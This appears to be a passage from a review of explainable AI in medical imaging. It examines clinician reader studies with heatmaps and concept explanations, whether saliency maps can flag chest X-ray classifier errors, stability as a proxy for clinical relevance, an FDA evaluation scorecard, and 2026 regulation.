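Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They tested the same 35 neurosurgeons who rated heatmaps as more plausible when they agreed with the model. The doctors judged whether the tumour in each of up to 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They judged each scan first on their own, again after seeing the model's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap. The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans. The last two rows of the table come from the paper's counts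 of decisions.

| | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was right (670 decisions) | 86% | 91% | 92% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (89 decisions) | 56% | 47% | 48% |

The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the 6-point rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35). Without the middle column, readers could mistake the whole rise for an effect of the explanations. Even with both kinds of help, the doctors did no better than the model alone, which scored 88%.

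The prediction led doctors to correct 36 wrong answers, but also to abandon 8 right ones. A useful heatmap would have helped them spot the model's errors and recover those 8 answers. After seeing the heatmap, doctors corrected 3 of the 47 answers that both they and the model had gotten wrong, but in 2 other cases they switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one.

Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they mark a region without describing a clinical feature or giving a reason that a doctor could check. The study may also have missed a small benefit, because the doctors had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again, and because only three scans had a wrong prediction.

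The doctors' trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, before they had seen any heatmaps. Their trust was 6.6 after they had used the model and its heatmaps on all the scans. Measuring trust only at the beginning and end might have made the heatmaps seem responsible for the increase.

### Do higher scores predict better performance?

Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods on how truthfully each reflected the model's decisions, and chose SmoothGrad because it did best. Even so, showing doctors its heatmaps alongside the model's prediction had no measurable benefit over showing the prediction alone. Because the doctors saw only one method, we can't tell from the experiment whether a lower-scoring one would have done worse.

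In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) compared two explanation methods on automatic metrics and human performance. They trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and with a method that combines the attention weights from all the model's layers. Three radiologists diagnosed 160 chest X-rays, first with the model's prediction and then with a saliency map as well. The table gives the automatic scores for the collection those X-rays came from.

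| Measure | Attention-based map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence as the most important patches disappear (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Confidence as the least important patches disappear (higher) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Share of the highlighted area inside the marked pneumothorax (higher) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of maps from different trainings (higher) | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Maps that radiologists rated useful | 47% | 39% |
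| Share of pneumothoraces found, before and after the map | 61%, 64% | no improvement |

The attention-based maps scored better on every automatic metric, often by a wide margin, and diagnosis improved only with them. But accuracy rose from 61% to 64%, which is just 3 more correct answers out of 135. With only two methods, the one with better scores would also lead in human performance half the time by chance.

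The usefulness ratings poorly predicted what the radiologists did. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, they rated the attention-based and Grad-CAM maps about equally useful. The attention-based maps scored higher overall mainly because of cases in which the model was wrong, where radiologists rated 41 of 90 useful, compared with 27 of 90 for Grad-CAM. Some maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, and the radiologists said afterwards that this helped them see the model's weaknesses. Yet the maps hardly changed their answers when the model was wrong. Where it had missed a pneumothorax, the radiologists found it in 49 of 120 readings before they saw a map and 51 afterwards, across all types of map.

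A better test would show people maps from many methods for the same model, with different people seeing different methods, and check whether higher-scoring maps lead to better decisions. It would also need maps that should fail and maps that should succeed. Wollek and colleagues included both kinds, but only ten random maps and ten drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax.

For text, the eagle-and-penguin study came closer to such a test because it compared two scores for the same written explanations. It found that plausibility ratings were almost unrelated to how well people could predict the model's behavior.

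### Why the order of readings matters

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer much stronger evidence that a high-scoring map helps people. Its Grad-CAM maps had a mean IoU of 0.72 with the areas radiologists had marked, and a hit rate of 0.91. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without the maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

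However, the radiologists always read the images without the maps first. They had already seen every image by the second reading, so they might have been faster and more accurate even without a map.

An experimenter can separate the effect of the map from that of a second look by having half the readers start with the map. Suppose the map raises accuracy by 1 point and a second look at the same images raises it by 2. Readers who get the map second will seem to gain 3 points from it. Readers who get the map first will score 1 point lower with it than without it, because the second look helps them more than the map did. The average of +3 and −1 is 1, the map's true effect. Nady and colleagues report no such control, so their 3.2 points could come from the map, the second look or both.

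The radiologists also never read the images with only the model's prediction. The model was right on more than 99% of its test images, so if a heatmap revealed the model's answer, the radiologists could have done nearly as well by copying it. The 912 test images came from only 24 patients, so many show the same lungs, and the results are less certain than they would be with 912 unrelated images.

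### Explanations that did help

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists did better with the model's diagnosis and an explanation than with the diagnosis alone. Each of the 76 doctors diagnosed 16 close-up images of skin, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. In one round they saw only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named a visual feature that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma or moles and outlined where it appeared.

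The doctors' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The difference was statistically significant but small, less than half an image per doctor. Of the 76 doctors, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The order of the rounds is a weakness here too, because every doctor saw the explanations in the second round. Chanda and colleagues did not tell the doctors that the images were the same, and they cite research in which doctors had poor memory for medical images. The doctors are therefore less likely to have remembered particular cases, but they may still have become more used to the task or paid more attention in the second round.

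The results may differ from the neurosurgeons' because these explanations named a feature and marked its location, which a dermatologist could check by looking at the skin. The neurosurgeons' heatmaps only highlighted an area, so the doctor had to guess what the model had detected there. The amount of information may matter as well. An earlier experiment by Chanda's team found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. It showed every feature the model had detected, even when the model's confidence was low, whereas the later experiment showed only the features with the highest confidence. But the earlier experiment also used a less accurate classifier and asked the doctors to rate their own confidence and trust, so the number of features may not explain the difference in results.

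The improvement doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. The classifier predicts the diagnosis and the visual features in separate output layers, and it learned the features from dermatologists' annotations, so it could correctly name a feature in the skin that had little to do with its diagnosis. A dermatologist might still find this useful as a second opinion about the skin, even if it doesn't explain how the model reached its diagnosis.

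Another experiment avoided the problem of order by using separate groups. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Mean balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those who saw only the model's output and 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from healthy X-rays. Radiologists must have correctly cleared about 77% of these with explanations and 68% without. The explanations apparently helped them dismiss false alarms but not find more disease.

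### Ratings and results in 51 studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had only 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they counted any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

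The table shows the results of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome. "Clinical utility" is whether clinicians found the explanations useful for their work, and "safety" is mainly whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
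| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical utility | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Many of the results for understanding and trust, which look good in the table, are self-reported. One of the eight low-risk studies tested what 27 ophthalmologists had understood from six kinds of model output and found that they often overestimated their understanding.

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are also weaker evidence than they appear. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study among them, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Nearly all of that rise came from the model's prediction, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that the heatmap added no significant improvement. The total therefore mixes studies of what explanations add with studies of the combined effect of a model and its explanations.

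Three of the low-risk studies compared people's accuracy with explanations to accuracy with the prediction alone, and none found a gain. One was the study with neurosurgeons, and another tested medical geneticists. In the third, 28 clinicians assessing possible breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another low-risk study, 45 physicians in a working emergency department saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays of patients with possible COVID-19, but did not change their diagnoses.

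The review leaves out both the dermatologist study and the chest X-ray experiment with separate groups, although both were published in the period it covers. Its search required a term for surveys or questionnaires, so it may have missed reader studies that measured accuracy without using such terms. Including these two studies would make the evidence on accuracy more mixed.

Heatmaps and other attribution methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that use clinical concepts, as the dermatologists' did, and in those that use examples, such as similar past cases or an altered scan that would change the model's answer. Studies of prostate MRI partly support this. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly because the maps located lesions inaccurately, while seven radiologists in another responded well to concept-based explanations.

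The strongest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, more than any other in the review. They preferred altered images to LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, and understood the altered images better. But they were not medical experts, so their preferences are weak evidence of what would help a radiologist.

### When the model is wrong

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 geneticists to choose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected" for each of 18 photographs of children's faces. The geneticists answered first without help and then with a model's predictions. Thirteen of them also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to each prediction. The researchers chose the images so that the model was wrong on one in three.

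The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, and how confidence changed on a five-point scale.

| Change after seeing the model's output | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy, model wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence, model right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, model wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

With explanations, the geneticists became more confident in their answers when the model was right and less confident when it was wrong. But a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by about 20 points whether or not they saw an explanation. They may have suspected an error without knowing the correct answer. The groups were small, so the differences in confidence may also be due to chance.

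A model can also be wrong systematically, which gives an explanation a better chance of revealing the fault. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* with models, some of which they had deliberately biased. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the models' predictions with explanations and 231 without.

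Seeing a standard model's predictions and explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. This gain includes the benefit of the predictions alone. A biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

These explanations had pointed to the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Similarly, the explanations that highlighted snow behind the wolves helped students trained in machine learning recognise a bad classifier. But the clinicians had to infer a flaw in the model from the highlighted area while also diagnosing a patient, and a more faithful map would not have made that inference for them.

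Ud Din and colleagues describe another experiment with a similar result, which they left out of their main analysis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions about mammograms, 92 radiologists relied on wrong suggestions just as much with a heatmap, or a heatmap with numerical details, as without either. A faulty explanation method can't be the reason, because no method produced the explanations. They also cite an eye-tracking study that suggests another reason. Physicians in that study spent no more time looking at explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

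Two of the six studies in the review that explicitly tested safety found harm. In the breast cancer study, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. In the other, 10 clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even on cases chosen because the model was wrong. The review gives no comparable figure without explanations, so this is clear evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that explanations caused it. In the study with mixed results, explanations made six radiologists more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

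Both studies with positive results used explanations designed to make doctors think again. In one, 10 doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the model. In the other, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these explanations worked because doctors had to compare alternatives rather than look passively at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but both studies were small and came from the same research group.

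## Can explanation scores be relied on in clinical imaging?

Radiology accounts for 77% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, according to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*. Nobody can run a reader study for every explanation method on every device, so developers and hospitals would like a score that can be calculated automatically. A hospital could use such a score to warn a doctor that a particular prediction is probably wrong, and a developer could use it instead of clinicians' judgment to choose an explanation method.

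### Can a heatmap flag a wrong prediction?

Hospitals often show a heatmap beside a prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. A computer could run a crude version of this check on every X-ray by measuring how much of the heatmap lies inside the chest. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* A warning would help most at a new hospital, where classifiers often do worse and nobody has yet labelled the X-rays.

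They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that Qiu also used. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier labelled up to 12 findings per image as present or absent, for a total of 303,768 decisions per classifier. Panels of radiologists agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi images, while the NIH labels came from written reports.

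Between 47% and 66% of flags (decisions that a finding is present) were wrong, depending on the classifier and the site, so a good warning could have caught many errors.

Chapagai and colleagues summarise each heatmap by its anatomical enrichment:

Anatomical enrichment = share of the attribution inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

Enrichment is the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 96% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share matters because hospitals frame X-rays differently, and on a tightly cropped image even a useless map has most of its attribution inside the chest. A segmentation program outlines the lungs and heart, so radiologists don't have to mark the images.

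Enrichment measures plausibility automatically, but it is lenient because a map that highlights the wrong lung still gets a full score. The hit rate is stricter, but it requires people to mark the area of each finding, and it counts how often the map's highest point falls inside that area. On 520 findings from the Stanford images, which belong to CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point.

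Hit rates varied widely around this average, depending on the finding. The convolutional network's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at NIH, where a box in a fixed position would also do well, and 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi. Hit rates can also be low outside chest X-rays. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, cites a mammography study in which three heatmap methods scored between 0.30 and 0.41.

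Chapagai and colleagues tested whether enrichment could warn of wrong flags by comparing it with the classifier's confidence, measured as the distance between the classifier's score and the threshold for a flag. For each measure, they used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

They also combined confidence with a check on whether the classifier gave the same answer for the mirror image of the X-ray. They fitted this error detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and applied it to the other half and to the new hospitals. The last two columns of the table show how much the AUC changed when they added enrichment.

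| Site | Confidence alone, convolutional network | Enrichment alone, convolutional network | Change from adding enrichment, convolutional network | Change from adding enrichment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The largest gain was 0.005, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either classifier at any site. The maps changed when Chapagai and colleagues randomised the classifiers' final layers, so they were not simply broken. LIME and SHAP also failed on the transformer, as Grad-CAM had, with an AUC of enrichment between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

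Wrong flags were usually as plausible as correct ones. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both, and fewer than 3% of flags fell below 1. A check for attention outside the chest will rarely find any with this network, and most of its mistakes happen inside the chest. A narrower region for each disease might separate correct flags from wrong ones better, but Chapagai and colleagues tested only this summary of the map. They suggest that disagreement between explanation methods, which was large, might behave differently.

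### A relation that reversed between hospitals

Enrichment carried some information about the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, where its AUC was 0.618, but adding it made the error detector worse. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector had learned to treat them as more likely errors. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right.

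A difference in the mix of findings can produce such a reversal. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8 and maps for pleural thickening always have 1.4, whether the flag is right or wrong. At one hospital, 30% of heart flags and 50% of thickening flags are correct, so high enrichment seems to indicate that a flag is more likely to be wrong. At another, 70% of heart flags and 30% of thickening flags are correct, so it seems to indicate the opposite. Enrichment doesn't help a doctor at either hospital tell which heart flags are wrong.

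The real results fit this account. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the median AUC of the convolutional network's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. They conclude that much of the change came from which findings the classifier flagged and how often each flag was wrong. Label quality may also have contributed, because some flags counted as wrong at NIH were probably real findings missing from the written reports.

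The effect at NIH was weaker than the word "reversed" may suggest, with an AUC of 0.484 and a confidence interval that included 0.5. The relation was almost absent at that site and modest at another, which is still enough of a difference to make a detector unsafe to transfer. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi made the weight on enrichment positive, but the AUC rose by only 0.009, which could be due to chance.

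The convolutional network flagged 1,160 findings in Hanoi. If a hospital kept a random half of them, about 328 of the 580 would be wrong. That number would fall to about 292 if it kept the half with the highest enrichment, and to about 244 if it kept the half with the highest confidence. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than choosing at random.

The heatmaps also changed between hospitals in ways that did not predict performance. For four of ten findings, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest in Hanoi than at NIH. Yet its average AUC, which measures how well it ranks X-rays with a finding above those without it, was higher in Hanoi (0.893 against 0.829), probably because the labels were cleaner. A hospital that monitored enrichment could notice a difference in its images, but it could not tell whether the predictions had become less reliable.

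### Why a class activation map is not a second opinion

For some networks, simple arithmetic links the map to the prediction. The last layers of DenseNet-121 average each feature map over the whole image, multiply each average by a learned weight for the finding, and add the results to a constant *b*. A class activation map uses the same feature maps and the same weights but leaves out the averaging. If *A*ₖ(*u*) is the value of feature map *k* in cell *u*, and *w*ₖ is its weight, then:

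Map in cell *u* = Σ *w*ₖ · *A*ₖ(*u*), summed over all feature maps *k*

Average of the map over all cells = class score − *b*

If a map has four cells with values 6, 2, 1 and −1, their average is 2, so with *b* = −1 the class score is 1. A map with 2 in every cell has the same average and therefore the same score. The map shows how the evidence is spread over the image, but the score fixes the total, so a high score and a strongly positive map express the same result. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative cells set to zero.

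Suppose the network misclassifies the shadow of a rib as a nodule. The nodule score will be high, and the map will highlight the shadow. A doctor who recognises the rib can catch the error. But if the doctor treats the highlight as confirmation of the score, they count the same evidence twice, because both come from the network's response to the shadow.

Enrichment depends on where the evidence lies, not on how much there is, so the arithmetic alone doesn't make it useless. In the four-cell example, the first map would have a higher enrichment than the second if the cell with the 6 were the only one in the chest. Among flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with confidence. Enrichment failed because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest whether or not the finding is real. It did no better on the transformer, which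 has no averaging layer of this kind.

### Missed findings and thresholds

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the classifier missed. When the convolutional network did not flag a finding, its map tended to be more concentrated on the chest if the finding was present. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network found some evidence but not enough to reach the threshold. A near miss is already visible in the network's score, so enrichment again added almost nothing to a detector fitted at NIH. When they refitted the detector with labels from the new hospital, enrichment raised the AUC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 and 0.052 for the two classifiers at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

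A hospital with such labels could probably make better use of them by resetting the thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lungs (oedema) well above most others, with an AUC of 0.83. But with the threshold from NIH, it flagged only about 1 of the 121 oedema cases. Heatmaps shown only with flagged X-rays could not have warned anyone about the missed cases.

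Chapagai and colleagues recommend basing monitoring on the model's confidence. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) similarly propose replacing static explanations with calibrated confidence scores, alerts for unfamiliar inputs and relevant past cases. The X-ray results only partly support using confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points, but in Hanoi 42% of the convolutional network's remaining flags were still false. The X-ray study shows that this summary of a heatmap cannot detect errors, but it included no human readers, so it does not rule out that a radiologist could detect them by looking at the heatmap.

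### Can stability stand in for clinical judgment?

Brain imaging needs an automatic score just as much. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviewed 75 studies and found that 26 did not validate their explanations. Another 31 did so only qualitatively, often by comparing the highlighted regions with those in earlier publications.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, 2026) looked for a metric that could fill the gap. It tested seven metrics on eight attribution methods, using several types of network, two prediction tasks and MRI scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, a large study of Alzheimer's disease. It compared the metrics with three kinds of clinical evidence. The first was voxel-based morphometry, which compares scans point by point to find where the amount of tissue differs between groups of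 people. The second was the statistical association between the volumes of whole brain regions and the models' predictions, and the third was the judgment of expert radiologists.

Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with the clinical evidence. Metrics also often depended more on the type of network than on the quality of the explanation, a problem that removal scores have shown elsewhere. Only one metric, robustness, did well throughout. The study defines it as the stability of a method's maps when researchers retrain the same model from different random starting weights. Robustness agreed strongly with all three kinds of clinical evidence, depended on the explanation method rather than the network, and was quick to compute. The study concludes that it is a good substitute for clinical validity.

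The correlation is useful, but it does not show that a stable map is correct. All three kinds of evidence concern the brain and what experts expect to see, so agreement with them is a form of plausibility. None of them shows which parts of a scan a particular model used.

One explanation method could score higher than another on stability and clinical agreement but lower on faithfulness. Suppose a disease shrinks the left and right hippocampus equally, and researchers train a model four times. Either side is enough for the diagnosis, so two of the models rely on the left and two on the right. A faithful method highlights the side each model uses. A second method highlights both sides regardless of the model.

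| Measure | Faithful method | Fixed map of both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (average IoU between trainings) | 0.33 | 1 |
| IoU with the region the disease affects | 0.50 | 1 |
| Describes what each model used | Yes | No |

The four models form six pairs, and the faithful maps match in only two of them, which gives the 0.33. The fixed map scores higher on stability and clinical agreement, although it contains no information about any of the models. A method that mainly traces anatomy can benefit in the same way, because its maps will change little between trainings and will often fall on structures that interest a radiologist.

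A map can be stable and faithful but have no clinical value. If every training run learns the same shortcut, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, a good method will highlight that shortcut every time.

Evidence from real models is mixed. In Arun and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, XRAI gave the most similar maps across two training runs but failed the weight-randomisation test. In Wollek and colleagues' study of collapsed lungs, however, the more stable of two methods also did better on removal tests. Chakroborty and Liu (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness*, found that guided backpropagation gave spatially consistent maps for Alzheimer's MRI and emphasised clinically important regions, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was unstable and matched those regions poorly. This fits the link between stability and clinical relevance,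 but guided backpropagation's maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network, so their consistency may come partly from the image rather than the model.

A direct test would use tasks with a known answer, such as the brain-scan tasks that Siegel, Cole and colleagues built. Researchers could train each model from that study several times, rank the explanation methods by stability, and check whether the most stable methods also put the most attribution in the correct region. Even a positive result might not apply to other kinds of images.

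Until someone does this, low stability is more informative than high stability. If a method's maps differ greatly between trainings, either the models rely on different evidence or the method is unreliable, and a doctor should not read one map as a fact about the disease. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* lists correctness and confidence in the explanation as separate items, and recommends repeated training as a way to estimate confidence. A hospital usually can't retrain a product it buys, so it would depend on the manufacturer for this estimate.

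### A scorecard from FDA researchers

In *Evaluating Explainability*, FDA researchers Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for combining scores on four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness, which includes time saved as well as better performance. A revised version appeared in a journal in January 2026.

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, for example through noise or a small movement of the patient. It therefore resembles the sensitivity metric that Kowsar and colleagues used. Unlike stability across trainings, consistency involves only one trained model, so a hospital could measure it on a product it has bought.

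Lago and colleagues want evaluators to apply the criteria in the order given. The first three need only existing data, while usefulness requires a study with medical professionals. That way, evaluators don't run the expensive study on an explanation method that has already failed an earlier test.

A scorecard reports the results and describes the method, its intended use, its limitations and how the evaluators tested it. Lago and colleagues demonstrate the criteria on two heatmap methods for a model that detects lesions in mammograms. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures how much each contributes to the prediction. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's feature maps, whichever class the network predicts. The images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing a patient. The table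 arranges their results for Ablation CAM under the scorecard's headings.

| Part of the scorecard | Entry for Ablation CAM |
|---|---|
| Overview | Heatmap for one prediction, computed after training |
| Context of use | Clinicians looking for breast lesions with the help of a detection model |
| Limitations | Synthetic images only; model trained on 7 mm lesions in fatty breasts and tested on 5 mm lesions |
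| Validation setting | 150 images, half of them with one lesion |
| Consistency | Maps varied with radiation dose and rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable |
| Plausibility | Higher IoU with the true lesion than Eigen CAM |
| Fidelity | Maps changed and accuracy fell when the researchers disturbed the model or masked the highlighted area |
| Usefulness | Not tested |

A hospital would learn much more from a card like this than from a few attractive heatmaps. The entry for usefulness would be especially valuable, because missing usefulness results are easy to overlook in a brochure.

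The order of the tests is harder to defend. Lago and colleagues give the example of a faithful heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image because a flawed classifier relies on that information. Under their procedure, evaluators would discard this heatmap as implausible before measuring its fidelity, even though it reveals the classifier's flaw. Testing fidelity first would avoid this with little extra work, since neither test needs new readers.

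The fidelity test used by Lago and colleagues also needs careful interpretation. In one example, they mask the area the heatmap highlights most. The model's prediction stays the same but the heatmap changes a lot, which they take as a sign of higher fidelity. An ordinary removal test would lead to the opposite conclusion, because the model evidently did not need that area. Lago and colleagues recognise part of this problem and recommend reporting the model's accuracy alongside the change in the heatmap.

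Lago and colleagues set no passing scores in their framework, leaving others to choose and justify a threshold for each task and type of image. The framework was partly modelled on earlier guidelines by Jin and colleagues, who applied them to 16 heatmap methods for brain tumours and knee injuries. According to *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, they judged all 16 inadequate for clinical use. A manufacturer free to set its own thresholds could reach a more favourable result with the same methods.

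### What regulators ask for in 2026

The scorecard is not an FDA requirement. The 2026 article includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's views or policy.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should include when they apply to market an AI-enabled device. It covers the user interface, labelling, risk assessment, data, validation and monitoring after release. It has appendices on transparency, performance validation, usability and model cards, which are short summaries of how a model works and performs, but none devoted to scoring explanations. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, not a requirement. In July 2026, the FDA still listed the document as "not for implementation". The agency has put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, below its highest priorities.

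The FDA completed one document on AI-enabled devices in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, but it covers how manufacturers can plan later changes to a device. In August 2026, the agency issued a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on devices that use generative AI, a category that could include models that write reasons for a diagnosis. The FDA issued the paper to gather opinions, and it creates no duties. It received more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*.

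Imaging software is still regulated. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* explains that US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices, but not software that analyses medical images. Adding a heatmap therefore doesn't help a manufacturer avoid review. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also published joint, non-binding principles on transparency. These recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, where appropriate, how the model works.

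The European Union's AI Act is binding and classifies many AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, but its main duties for these devices do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028. Providers will then have to make the devices transparent enough for hospitals to interpret and use the output properly, and supply instructions that cover human oversight and the system's limitations. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but according to the review, this right does not extend to medical devices. EU data-protection law does not give patients a general right to a technical explanation of every decision that involves AI either.

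The field has no accepted standard for scoring explanations, so a regulator that wanted to require a minimum score would first have to choose a metric. The same review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, and only one used a formal measure of their quality. Many current metrics are newer than the survey, so the proportion of studies that formally measure explanation quality has probably risen, but hospitals still have no common way to compare the explanations that manufacturers offer.
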